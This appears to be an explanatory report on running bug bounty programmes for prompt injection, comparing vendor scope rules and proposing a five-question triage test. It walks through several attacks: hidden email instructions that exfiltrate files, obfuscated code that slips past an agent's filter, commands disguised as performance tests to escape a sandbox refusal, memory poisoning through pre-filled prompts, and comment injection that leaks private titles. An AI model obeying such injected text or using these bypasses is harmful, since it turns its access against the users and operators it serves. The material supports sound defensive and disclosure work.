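# Bug bounty programmes for prompt injection: what to accept, how to grade it and how to respond

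## Prompt injection and bug bounties: the background

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The operator is the company that sets the model up, and the user is the person using it. The term dates from 2022, when most models could only write text, so a successful injection mostly produced unwanted text. Many models now run as agents, which use tools to do things like send mail, browse or run code. An injection against an agent can move somebody's files or money.

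A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid vulnerability reports, and is an established practice in ordinary software. Google alone paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* (VRP stands for vulnerability reward program, Google's term for a bounty). Since 2023, several large AI developers have extended their programmes to cover prompt injection. The usual bounty rules fit prompt injection awkwardly because they suit flaws that an engineer can reproduce on demand and then remove.

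### Why a model confuses data with instructions

When someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, the harness (the ordinary software around the model, which grants permissions, runs tools and handles output) combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into one long text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Short markers called role tags label where each part came from. Developers train models to give the operator priority over the user, and to treat text from a tool as information rather than instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the computation prevents the model from following an instruction that appears inside tool tags.

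In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the labels are. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took real conversations and put the users' words inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text 76–88% "user", though it should have found almost no "user" signal if the tags determined how the model represented the text's role.

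The measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% where it registered most strongly. All four models were mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

There is a mathematical version of the point. Suppose an ideal observer looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must decide whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, apply a standard result from statistics, which puts the observer's lowest possible error rate at

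$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect observer trying to tell the two apart would be wrong one time in twenty. Single words clearly overlap, since "send" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers, where context has already changed the representation, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it, which is the weak point of their preprint. Their theorem also rules out only a guaranteed defence, not one that works nearly always, and it does not apply where software outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

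### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. For example, a customer sends a shop's support chatbot a message disguised as an instruction from the shop, and the bot grants a discount the shop never authorised.

In an indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. OpenAI calls this third-party injection. For example, a job applicant hides text in a CV, and a recruiter's screening model reads it and approves the applicant for interview. The recruiter did nothing unusual and has no reason to suspect anything.

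A jailbreak makes a model produce content its rules forbid, usually in the attacker's own session. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to explain how to synthesise a drug, which doesn't involve anyone else's account or data.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking partly overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role, and they treat jailbreaking as the broader class. Companies tend to divide the work according to who is harmed. Anthropic, for example, runs a separate Model Safety Bug Bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques that reliably get a model to give forbidden answers to any request.

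### From report to fix

A bounty programme begins when a company publishes a policy on what researchers may test and what it will pay for. The policy normally includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report with steps to reproduce it. In the first review, called triage, the company decides whether the report is valid, new and urgent, and who is responsible for it. Engineers then confirm the flaw and repair it. The company pays before or after the repair, depending on the programme, and agrees with the researcher on when they may publish.

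The policy that Anthropic posted on the bounty platform HackerOne in May 2026 has the usual terms. The company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. If several people report the same flaw, it pays only the first, and if one underlying issue causes several vulnerabilities, it pays one bounty for all of them. Most reports earn nothing under rules like these. Meta's programme for its Muse agent had accepted 64 findings out of more than 630 submissions, about one in ten, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

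A vulnerability disclosure programme works like a bounty programme but doesn't pay researchers. Anthropic ran one but has closed it to new submissions and now sends researchers to its bounty programme instead (Anthropic, 2026). The old terms included the safe harbour, the three-day acknowledgement and the requirement for a working proof of concept. The bounty programme added the rules on duplicates and shared causes, which makes sense because who reported first matters much more when only the first reporter is paid.

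### Where the ordinary assumptions fail

The classic web vulnerability is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. It suits a bounty programme very well. Triage is quick because the same input gives the same result every time. The repair is a parameterised query, which sets the structure of the command before any outside data arrives, so no wording of the attack then works on that query.

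An email containing a prompt injection may hijack an agent on one run and do nothing on the next, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One attack failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment. Against the same model operating a graphical interface, with no added safeguards, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance, success by the 200th would have been nearly certain, so some cases must have been much harder than others. A triager who tries a reported attack twice without success therefore has little evidence that it doesn't work.

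The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a database can separate commands from data because SQL has a formal grammar and a parser that applies it, while natural language has neither. Developers can mark off untrusted text with delimiters and warnings, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. A security boundary is a line that the system should enforce between what one party may read or do and what another may.

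The best-known official statement of this view is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Engineers can fix the classical kind, but David C thinks they cannot fix this one and should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks.

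Most of his advice concerns the system around the model. Designers should rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and when a model processes text from some party, they should reduce its privileges to that party's level. Operators should log tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Buyers should distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when websites adopted SQL long before they adopted the defences and a decade of data leaks followed.

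Models have improved since that warning. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results from July in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its headline, based on Anthropic's own tests, which recorded no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios.

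That is a real gain and weakens any claim that defences inside the model are futile, but it doesn't justify calling the problem "solved". If each scenario counts as one random draw, zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers keep adapting after the test set closes. Even a rate of 0.2% would be intolerable for SQL injection, where the accepted standard is zero. The Decoder itself notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

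David C points out that a filter that blocks one phrase leaves infinitely many paraphrases. Meta paid $90,000 for a report of a malicious web page that imitated the Muse agent's own browsing-tool messages, and it says its classifiers now catch the original technique and 100 variations. eWEEK notes that nobody independent has checked this and that Meta gave no false-positive rate. Even if the claim is accurate, 100 variations is a small sample of what an attacker could write. This variety also complicates bounties, because two researchers can submit different wordings that exploit the same permission, and it is not obvious whether they have found one underlying issue or two.

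Every prompt injection report has these problems. Some of them also occur in ordinary software, but only in unusual cases, such as when a timing bug reproduces intermittently or a patch misses a variant.

### How the programmes developed

On 8 August 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a severity table for AI flaws. The accompanying text, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, said that inserting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if it substantially changes the model's behaviour, and it excluded harm that affects only the attacker. On 26 October Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports to its existing bounty programme. These criteria also depended on harm to a victim and excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session.

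Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI on 6 October 2025. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables, and directed complaints about a model's content to the feedback button inside each product. The button records the model version and context that the safety teams need. By then Google had paid over $430,000 in total for AI-related reports, compared with $17 million across its programmes in 2025 alone.

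OpenAI had run a conventional security bounty since April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI lists third-party prompt injection among these risks and asks that the attack work at least half the time. Anthropic's public bounty policy followed on 7 May 2026. It covers infrastructure and code, and directs reports of jailbreaks and other content problems to a separate address.

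Rewards have kept rising. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* on 4 November 2026 that OpenAI had raised its maximum reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws of any kind, not just prompt injections.

### The mail assistant

A hypothetical mail assistant reads a user's mail, searches the user's files and can send messages. A researcher reports that hidden text in an incoming email makes the assistant send an invoice to an outside address without the user having to click anything.

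The attacker needs only the user's email address. When the message arrives, the harness passes its full text to the model, including the part a human reader would not see. The model responds with a request to search the files for an invoice and then a request to mail it out. The harness checks the assistant's permissions and carries out both requests, because the user has allowed the assistant to search files and send mail. This is exfiltration, which means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it. The attack is also zero-click, because the victim does nothing beyond using the product normally.

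TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, a commercial agent, through its connection to Gmail. Hidden content in one email led the agent to run the researchers' code on its server, and the warning to the user appeared only afterwards. The maker has since patched the flaw. The article also cites a survey in which 36% of consumers said they had given an agent access to their email.

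The NCSC's rule about privileges would stop the invented attack however it was worded, because the assistant could not search files or send mail while handling a stranger's email. But it would also be unable to send a copy of an invoice to a genuine supplier who asked for one, which is the kind of task people buy a mail assistant for.

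## Deciding which injections are reportable

The email used to steal an invoice is an easy case, and any programme that covers agents should accept a report of it. Most submissions are harder to judge. A company accepts or rejects them according to its scope text, the part of the policy that lists what it will and won't pay for. Five prominent programmes word this text quite differently.

### What the programmes ask for

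OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has the most direct wording. It covers cases where "attacker text is able to reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if they show "plausible and material harm". It rejects jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

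Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, defines what is reportable mainly by exclusion. It rules out injections that have no "security impact on users other than the attacker", attempts to leak the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". It also rules out content-related issues, where an attack changes only the model's wording and compromises no data or action, and cases where the model only simulates running code. The impacts that Microsoft (2025) gives for indirect injection range from exfiltration of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials.

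Anthropic's HackerOne policy doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes "issues related to model content and responses", giving jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. If an injection makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command, either phrase could apply, because the attack began in the model's response and ended in running code.

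Two notes about Claude Code help a little. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt that should appear before a command runs, but warns that a broad fix already under way will probably make many of them duplicates. It does not accept reports about auto-accept-edits mode, in which Claude Code may change any file in the working folder and other software may then execute the changed file. Anthropic holds the user who turned on that mode responsible. Together, the notes suggest that Anthropic will accept an injection that gets past a control in the harness. This is an inference, so anyone using the policy as a template should add a sentence that explicitly names prompt injection.

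0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, buys flaws in other companies' products, including the Cursor code editor, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft's Copilot. The central question in 0DIN's *Program Scope* is "can you achieve arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application?" A read means the application discloses data it should not, such as files, emails or API keys (passwords that programs use with each other). A write means it changes or deletes data. Execution covers shell commands, network requests to the attacker's servers and actions on third-party systems. If an attack affects only the model's output, 0DIN handles it on a separate track for models.

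### Google does accept prompt injections

The fifth programme, Google's, accepts some prompt injections, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues would all be out of scope.

The same article lists "rogue actions" and "sensitive data exfiltration" among the flaws that qualify, and Google's own examples of both are prompt injections. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of these examples. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The other is an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account, which is very nearly the mail assistant's flaw. According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a rogue action is an attack that modifies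 accounts or data "with a security impact".

The door example is realistic. Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent users of Google's Gemini assistant emails and calendar invitations containing hidden instructions. When a user later asked Gemini about their messages or events, the instructions made it switch on appliances in the user's home, record the user over Zoom or find the user's location through the browser. Google deployed dedicated mitigations after the researchers disclosed the attacks.

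Google does exclude reports that concern only content. Its first criteria for AI reports ruled out incorrect model output that had no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm" (Google, 2023). The 2025 programme kept that principle, and Kotsovinos and Flynn directed "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback button. An injection that makes Gemini open a door therefore belongs in the bounty programme, but the same trick belongs with the feedback team if it only makes Gemini write something offensive.

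A researcher who believed the press summary might not report a serious flaw, and a company that copied the supposed exclusion would turn away the reports it most needs. Researchers also can't count on an outside buyer to accept a Google injection, because 0DIN marks prompt injection "N/A" beside Gemini in Google Workspace and doesn't explain why.

### A test in five questions

These scope texts have enough in common to yield a test that a triager can apply to any report:

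1. Did the attacker control content that a victim's system read?
2. Did the attack affect someone other than the reporter?
3. Did it cross a security boundary?
4. Did it cause a concrete read, write or execution?
5. Can the owner take a discrete step to fix it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. A triager can usually answer the first two from the report alone. The third requires some knowledge of the product's permissions, the fourth requires a successful reproduction, and the fifth requires an engineer.

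**Control of the content.** The attacker needs a realistic way to get text in front of the model, though the route can be unusual. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a coding assistant that added a file's name, and the injection it contained, to the user's prompt. An attacker who can give the victim a folder can choose the names of the files in it. An attack does not meet this criterion if it depends on text that only the victim could have written, such as the custom instructions in the victim's own settings.

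The victim of an injection can be a company. In the earlier shop chatbot example, the attacker typed the injection directly and the shop lost money on an unauthorised discount. A rule that accepted only indirect injections would exclude that case.

A reportable injection should affect someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's wording counts only harm to other users, which leaves out the shop, because it is not a user of its own chatbot. Google's older phrase, "Google or user harm", covers both the operator and its customers and is the better one to copy. Reports should be judged by who would be harmed in a real attack, because a careful researcher will have tested only on a second account of their own, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's.

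**The boundary.** Whether an injection crossed a security boundary is hardest to decide for agents, because a hijacked agent often breaks no permission. In the invoice theft, the mail assistant searched files and sent mail, and the user had permitted both. The boundary therefore has to be defined by what each person may do, rather than by which actions the agent may take. A stranger may send a message to the user's inbox but may not read the user's files, and the injection gave the stranger a way to read them.

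Users can also move a boundary, which is how Anthropic justifies its position on auto-accept-edits mode. But someone who lets an agent edit files without asking for approval has not agreed to let a stranger choose the edits. Anthropic's rule seems fair only if the product makes that risk clear when the user switches the mode on.

0DIN's question about read, write or execution separates injections that do damage from those that only affect wording. A "read" has to mean that data reached someone who should not have it, because an agent that opens a private file and shows it to the file's owner has done nothing wrong. A "write" can be a change to a file, settings or saved memory. Sending a message or unlocking a door counts as execution even though no new code runs.

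OpenAI asks for **a discrete fix** only when a flaw falls outside its listed categories. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which has a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protection against exploitation at scale. Google has paid for both kinds, which also suggests that a discrete fix need not be a strict requirement.

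A "no" here should not disqualify a report that has passed the first four questions, since the victim has lost the files either way. The answer is more useful for deciding which team should own the report. The product team should own it if the company can remove a permission or add a confirmation step, and the model team should own it if only further training would help.

Some companies decline reports because they are already working on a larger fix. Microsoft may refuse a reward for patterns or categories for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". That is reasonable in principle, but outside researchers can't tell which patterns Microsoft has in mind. Anthropic's note about the Claude Code permission prompt is fairer because it names the affected area in advance.

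No programme requires all five answers to be yes:

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker controlled the content | Required | Present in its examples | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2. Someone else affected | Required | Required; Google itself counts | Required; must be a user | Not stated | Not stated |
| 3. Boundary crossed | Not required | Not required for abuse risks | Required in practice | Implied by "infrastructure and code" | Required |
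| 4. Read, write or execution | Required, or other material harm | Usual | Any qualifying security impact | Not stated | Required |
| 5. Discrete fix | Only for unlisted flaws | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The mail assistant case qualifies on every question. The attacker wrote the email, and the user was the victim. A file search and an outgoing message gave a stranger a file that only the user should control. The owner could fix the flaw by having the harness ask the user before sending an attachment to a new address.

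If each company owned the product, OpenAI would treat the report as third-party injection, provided the attack worked at least half the time, and Google would treat it as data exfiltration. Microsoft's exclusion for attacks that harm only the attacker would not apply. 0DIN would classify it as at least a read violation. Anthropic's decision is the hardest to predict, though a sent invoice is clearly more than "model content".

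Small changes to the report would alter the result. If the researcher pasted the hidden text into their own chat and received their own invoice, the report would fail the second question. If the email only made the assistant write its summary in rhyme, it would fail the fourth. If the assistant prepared the outgoing message and waited for the user to press send, the triager would have to check what the user could see at that point. The user would have had a fair chance to stop the attack if the strange address and the attachment were visible, but not if the only thing visible was a button marked "continue".

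### Whether to accept jailbreaks

All four developers keep jailbreaks out of these programmes, and Google has explained its reasons most fully. Google received more than 140 reports in the first year of its AI rewards, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's wider bounty programme.

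Google gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.
- A model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and full mitigation may be infeasible.

The second and third reasons also apply to indirect injection, which attackers can reword endlessly, but Google still pays for indirect injections. So the exclusion depends on the first reason, that nobody else's data or account is at stake.

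The first reason is a good one for a security team, but it doesn't make jailbreaks harmless. A person who extracts instructions for a weapon may hurt people who never used the chatbot. That harm occurs outside the product, where a triager can't reproduce it, and judging it takes expertise in weapons more than in software.

Academics and bug hunters have pressed Google to widen its scope. The company summarised their feedback as "do more" and agreed that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". A company that refuses to look at jailbreaks could also miss early warning of a technique that attackers will later use against its agents. Some jailbreaks exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, and the same trick might work when it arrives in an email.

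The developers handle jailbreak research through other channels. Google said it would offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports at a separate address, and 0DIN takes them through its models track. A smaller company can do something similar without spending much by keeping jailbreaks out of the injection queue and telling researchers where to send them.

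### The Copilot dispute

Whether a report is accepted can depend on how the vendor defines a vulnerability, as a public disagreement in January 2026 showed. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said he had found four security flaws in Microsoft Copilot. The security company TecnetOne lists them as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on file uploads, and command execution inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion.

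The upload flaw drew the most attention. Copilot blocks certain file types, but Russell encoded a forbidden file as ordinary text, which Copilot accepted, and then rebuilt the original inside the session.

The news site BleepingComputer covered the argument on 6 January. According to Mynavi News's summary of the article, Microsoft said it had assessed the reports against its published criteria. It said a report may be out of scope if the attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the reporter's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't regard as a vulnerability. These reasons correspond closely to the third, second and fourth questions of the test. Microsoft didn't say publicly which reason applied to which report.

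Russell's strongest reply, as TecnetOne reports it, was that Anthropic's Claude refuses the same inputs that Copilot accepts. This counters the claim that all language models behave this way and nothing can be done, because if one company can block the input, another probably can too. But the comparison addresses only the fifth question, whether a fix exists. It doesn't show that the upload trick would harm anyone, and a person who smuggles a forbidden file into their own session mostly affects themselves. The report would be much stronger if the file could reach another customer's session or damage Microsoft's servers.

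Other researchers disagreed with both sides. Some told BleepingComputer that the problem was simply poor input validation, meaning that Copilot didn't properly check what it received. Another described a Word document with invisible instructions that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That attack affects a victim, because one person can send the document to another. But it doesn't take or change any data, and Microsoft's programme excludes denial of service, meaning attacks that only stop something working.

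BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides defined "vulnerability" differently. If the term covers any behaviour the designer did not intend, every language model has an unlimited number of vulnerabilities and a bounty programme could never get through its queue of reports. Microsoft's definition keeps the queue manageable, but it gives the company a lot of discretion. Microsoft decides which of its controls are security boundaries, so it can treat a broken upload filter as minor by saying that the filter was never a boundary.

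A company can reduce that discretion by publishing a list of its boundaries before reports arrive. For the mail assistant, the list might include the boundary between one user's mailbox and another's, the boundary between an email's sender and the user's files, and the confirmation step before a payment. A researcher could then see that the upload filter was not on the list and argue that it should be.

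Microsoft did apply its definition consistently to a more serious case in the same month. HackingPassion describes an attack on Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link. The attacker's server then sent further commands, and the data theft continued after the victim closed Copilot, until the session expired. The attacker could obtain recently opened files and past conversations. Unlike Russell's four reports, this case had a victim and a clear loss of data. Microsoft patched the flaw about a week after Russell's disclosure.

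### Leaked system prompts

Two of Russell's reports concerned the system prompt, which researchers often extract because it is easy to recognise and feels secret. Microsoft explicitly excludes such attacks. According to TecnetOne, OWASP holds that exposure of a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, since an attacker can work out most of the rules by talking to the model and watching how it responds. OWASP sees a danger when the prompt holds sensitive data, when the operator relies on it to enforce a security policy, or when reading it helps the attacker gain further privileges.

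OWASP's rule is better for a company that builds on somebody else's model, because the company's own developers write the system prompt and may include things that don't belong there. If the mail assistant's prompt only describes its tone and duties, a leaked copy for practical purposes fails the fourth question. But if the prompt contains the password to the mail server, the attacker has read a credential that belongs to the operator, and 0DIN lists API keys among the data that count towards a read violation.

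In the second case, the flaw is both the leak and the model's access to the password. The developers should change the password and store it where the model never sees it. If they only trained the model not to reveal it, another attacker could still extract it with a clever question.

A flat exclusion like Microsoft's saves time, because most of these reports are worthless. It needs an exception for prompts that contain secrets, or researchers may not bother to report the few that matter.

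### Code that runs inside the agent's sandbox

Many agents can write and run code. Developers usually confine that code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from the rest of the system. A report of "code execution" in a sandbox may therefore describe an advertised feature of the agent. It sounds alarming to anyone trained on ordinary software, where code execution is among the worst things an attacker can achieve.

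Rubrik Zero Labs found that Copilot refused to run commands that list the processes and network connections in its sandbox, but ran them when the researchers disguised them as a harmless performance test. The researchers had in effect obtained an interactive Python session inside the sandbox. This defeated a safety check, but taken alone it gave them nothing that belonged to anyone else. The same is true of the access in Russell's report about the Linux environment.

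Salt Labs' attack on the Manus agent differs because the code came from a stranger's email. Manus had detected the firm's first hidden instruction, so the researchers tried several disguises. A rare way of writing JavaScript with very few characters got through because the agent ran the code while trying to decode it. TechRadar quotes the firm's conclusion that this was "a clear security boundary violation", since content from an untrusted email had run as code in the agent's environment.

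Salt Labs is right about the boundary, even if the sandbox held perfectly, because a user may run code in their own agent's sandbox but a stranger who emails them may not. The report, which Salt Labs submitted through Meta's bounty programme, passes the first four questions. The potential damage is less clear, since the researchers ran only a basic test statement and TechRadar mentions no stolen data. It would depend on what else an attacker could reach from the sandbox, such as the user's files or the key to their Gmail account.

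A user's own code can also cross a boundary if it reaches further than the designers intended. Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025) reports that the Dutch firm Eye Security found a way to run commands at system level in Copilot's Python sandbox. Microsoft, which permitted ordinary code in the sandbox but not system-level control, patched the flaw.

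A triager should therefore ask a reporter who supplied the code and what it could reach. "It ran" is not enough for a decision.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations, which lets an attacker influence answers long after the original attack. Researchers at Microsoft found companies doing this for advertising and named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

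Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The button appears only to summarise the page, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows it, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of such a recommendation.

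Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links taken from email traffic. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, so a website owner needs no technical skill. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often they worked. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported.

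This passes the test, although it resembles a content-related issue because the only visible effect is a change in what the assistant recommends. The company controlled the link and the user is the victim. Only the user should decide what the assistant remembers about them, so an outsider who adds an entry has crossed a boundary and performed a write. The owner also has a discrete fix, which is to ask the user before saving anything that came from a pre-filled prompt. By contrast, a web page that biases only its own summary leaves nothing behind and would fail the fourth question.

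Google's programme has a category that seems to cover memory poisoning. It is called context manipulation and applies to attacks that tamper with the context a victim's assistant works from. Microsoft's bounty text has no equivalent that names memory, but Microsoft has accepted memory poisoning as part of a larger attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security firm Varonis that combined malicious links with persistent memory poisoning and let Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft issued a CVE (a public identifier for a vulnerability) and patched it. CoSnitch leaked data, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft would pay for a poisoned memory that only skewed recommendations. A programme that covers an assistant with memory should state in its scope text whether it pays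 for such cases.

A programme should also say what it wants reported. One more website with a poisoned button is an abuse of the product, and the company may want to block that link. A researcher who shows that the assistant saves the instructions in such buttons without asking has found the flaw that makes them all work.

### When a vendor calls it social engineering

Bounty programmes commonly exclude social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving an attacker access. Anthropic excludes it and gives phishing as an example. The exclusion stops researchers from tricking employees and then claiming a reward. It is poorly suited to prompt injections in which the attacker deceives the model and the model then misleads the user.

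*Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos* (javoriuski, 2026) describes a dispute with Google over this. YouTube's assistant for creators, Ask Studio, can summarise the comments on their videos. The researcher left a comment containing instructions, and the assistant placed a notice of his choosing at the top of its summary, as though it came from YouTube. An attacker could post an innocent comment and edit the instructions in later, because YouTube does not notify creators of edits. The creator doesn't have to ask about comments, because clicking one of YouTube's suggested prompts also feeds them to the assistant.

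By his account, Google replied that the attack "required social engineering" and said it would not track the issue. He answered that the creator never sees the comment and trusts only Google's product.

He then made the attack stronger by having the assistant build a link to his own server with a video's title in the URL. Ask Studio can access a channel's videos, including private ones. When the creator clicked the link, the server received the title. Private titles can reveal unreleased work or personal matters, but Google still said it was not a bug.

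The first version changed only the assistant's words, so it fails the fourth question, though Google might have considered it under "phishing enablement", which Infosecurity Magazine lists among the qualifying categories. The second version moved data from the creator's account to a stranger and passes all five. It needed a click, but the link appeared inside Google's own tool, apparently endorsed by Google, and clicking it is hardly an extensive or unlikely action. Microsoft patched the Copilot attack that began with a single click on a link.

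Google's second refusal looks like a mistake on this evidence, but only the researcher's side is public, and he implies rather than states that the title he captured belonged to a private video. Google may also have had reasons that it did not give in its short reply.

He proposes that YouTube pass comments to the model with clear role boundaries. That would help less than he expects, because role labels constrain a model only weakly. YouTube could instead stop the assistant from showing outside links in a summary of comments, or withhold private titles from it while it reads the comments. Either change would work whatever the comments said.

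A scope text can prevent this sort of argument if it defines social engineering by what the victim had to do. Excluding the report is reasonable if the victim must ignore a clear warning or type a password into a strange website. If the victim only uses the product's own buttons and links as intended, the company should treat the report as an injection.

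## Choosing the products, test rules and reporting channel

Once the owner has settled which injections count, they must decide what researchers may test, how they may test it and where they should send their reports. These decisions are much easier to make before the programme opens than during a dispute.

### One channel or several

OpenAI runs two public bounties, one for safety and one for security. Staff from both triage the reports, and OpenAI may move a report between them depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so researchers whose reports are moved face mostly familiar terms. The safety bounty lets OpenAI accept problems that a conventional security team would turn away, such as an agent that performs disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale.

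Reports are most likely to get lost in the handover between teams. OpenAI's safety bounty covers data theft by third-party injection, but the company asks for reports of access "beyond authorized permissions" to go to its security bounty. The theft of an invoice from the mail assistant fits both descriptions. If two people reported it to different bounties, OpenAI could tell each of them that they were first, unless the teams share a list of open cases.

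Anthropic separates its programmes more sharply. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts only universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They also get free access to a copy of the model with the live filters. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A separate programme makes sense because the questions are sensitive and few security triagers could grade the answers.

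An indirect injection can fall outside both programmes. It is rarely a universal jailbreak, and the security bounty excludes problems with model responses. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting other model problems but does not mention a reward. The safety programme's page also directs reports of technical flaws to Anthropic's old disclosure programme, which now redirects researchers to the security bounty.

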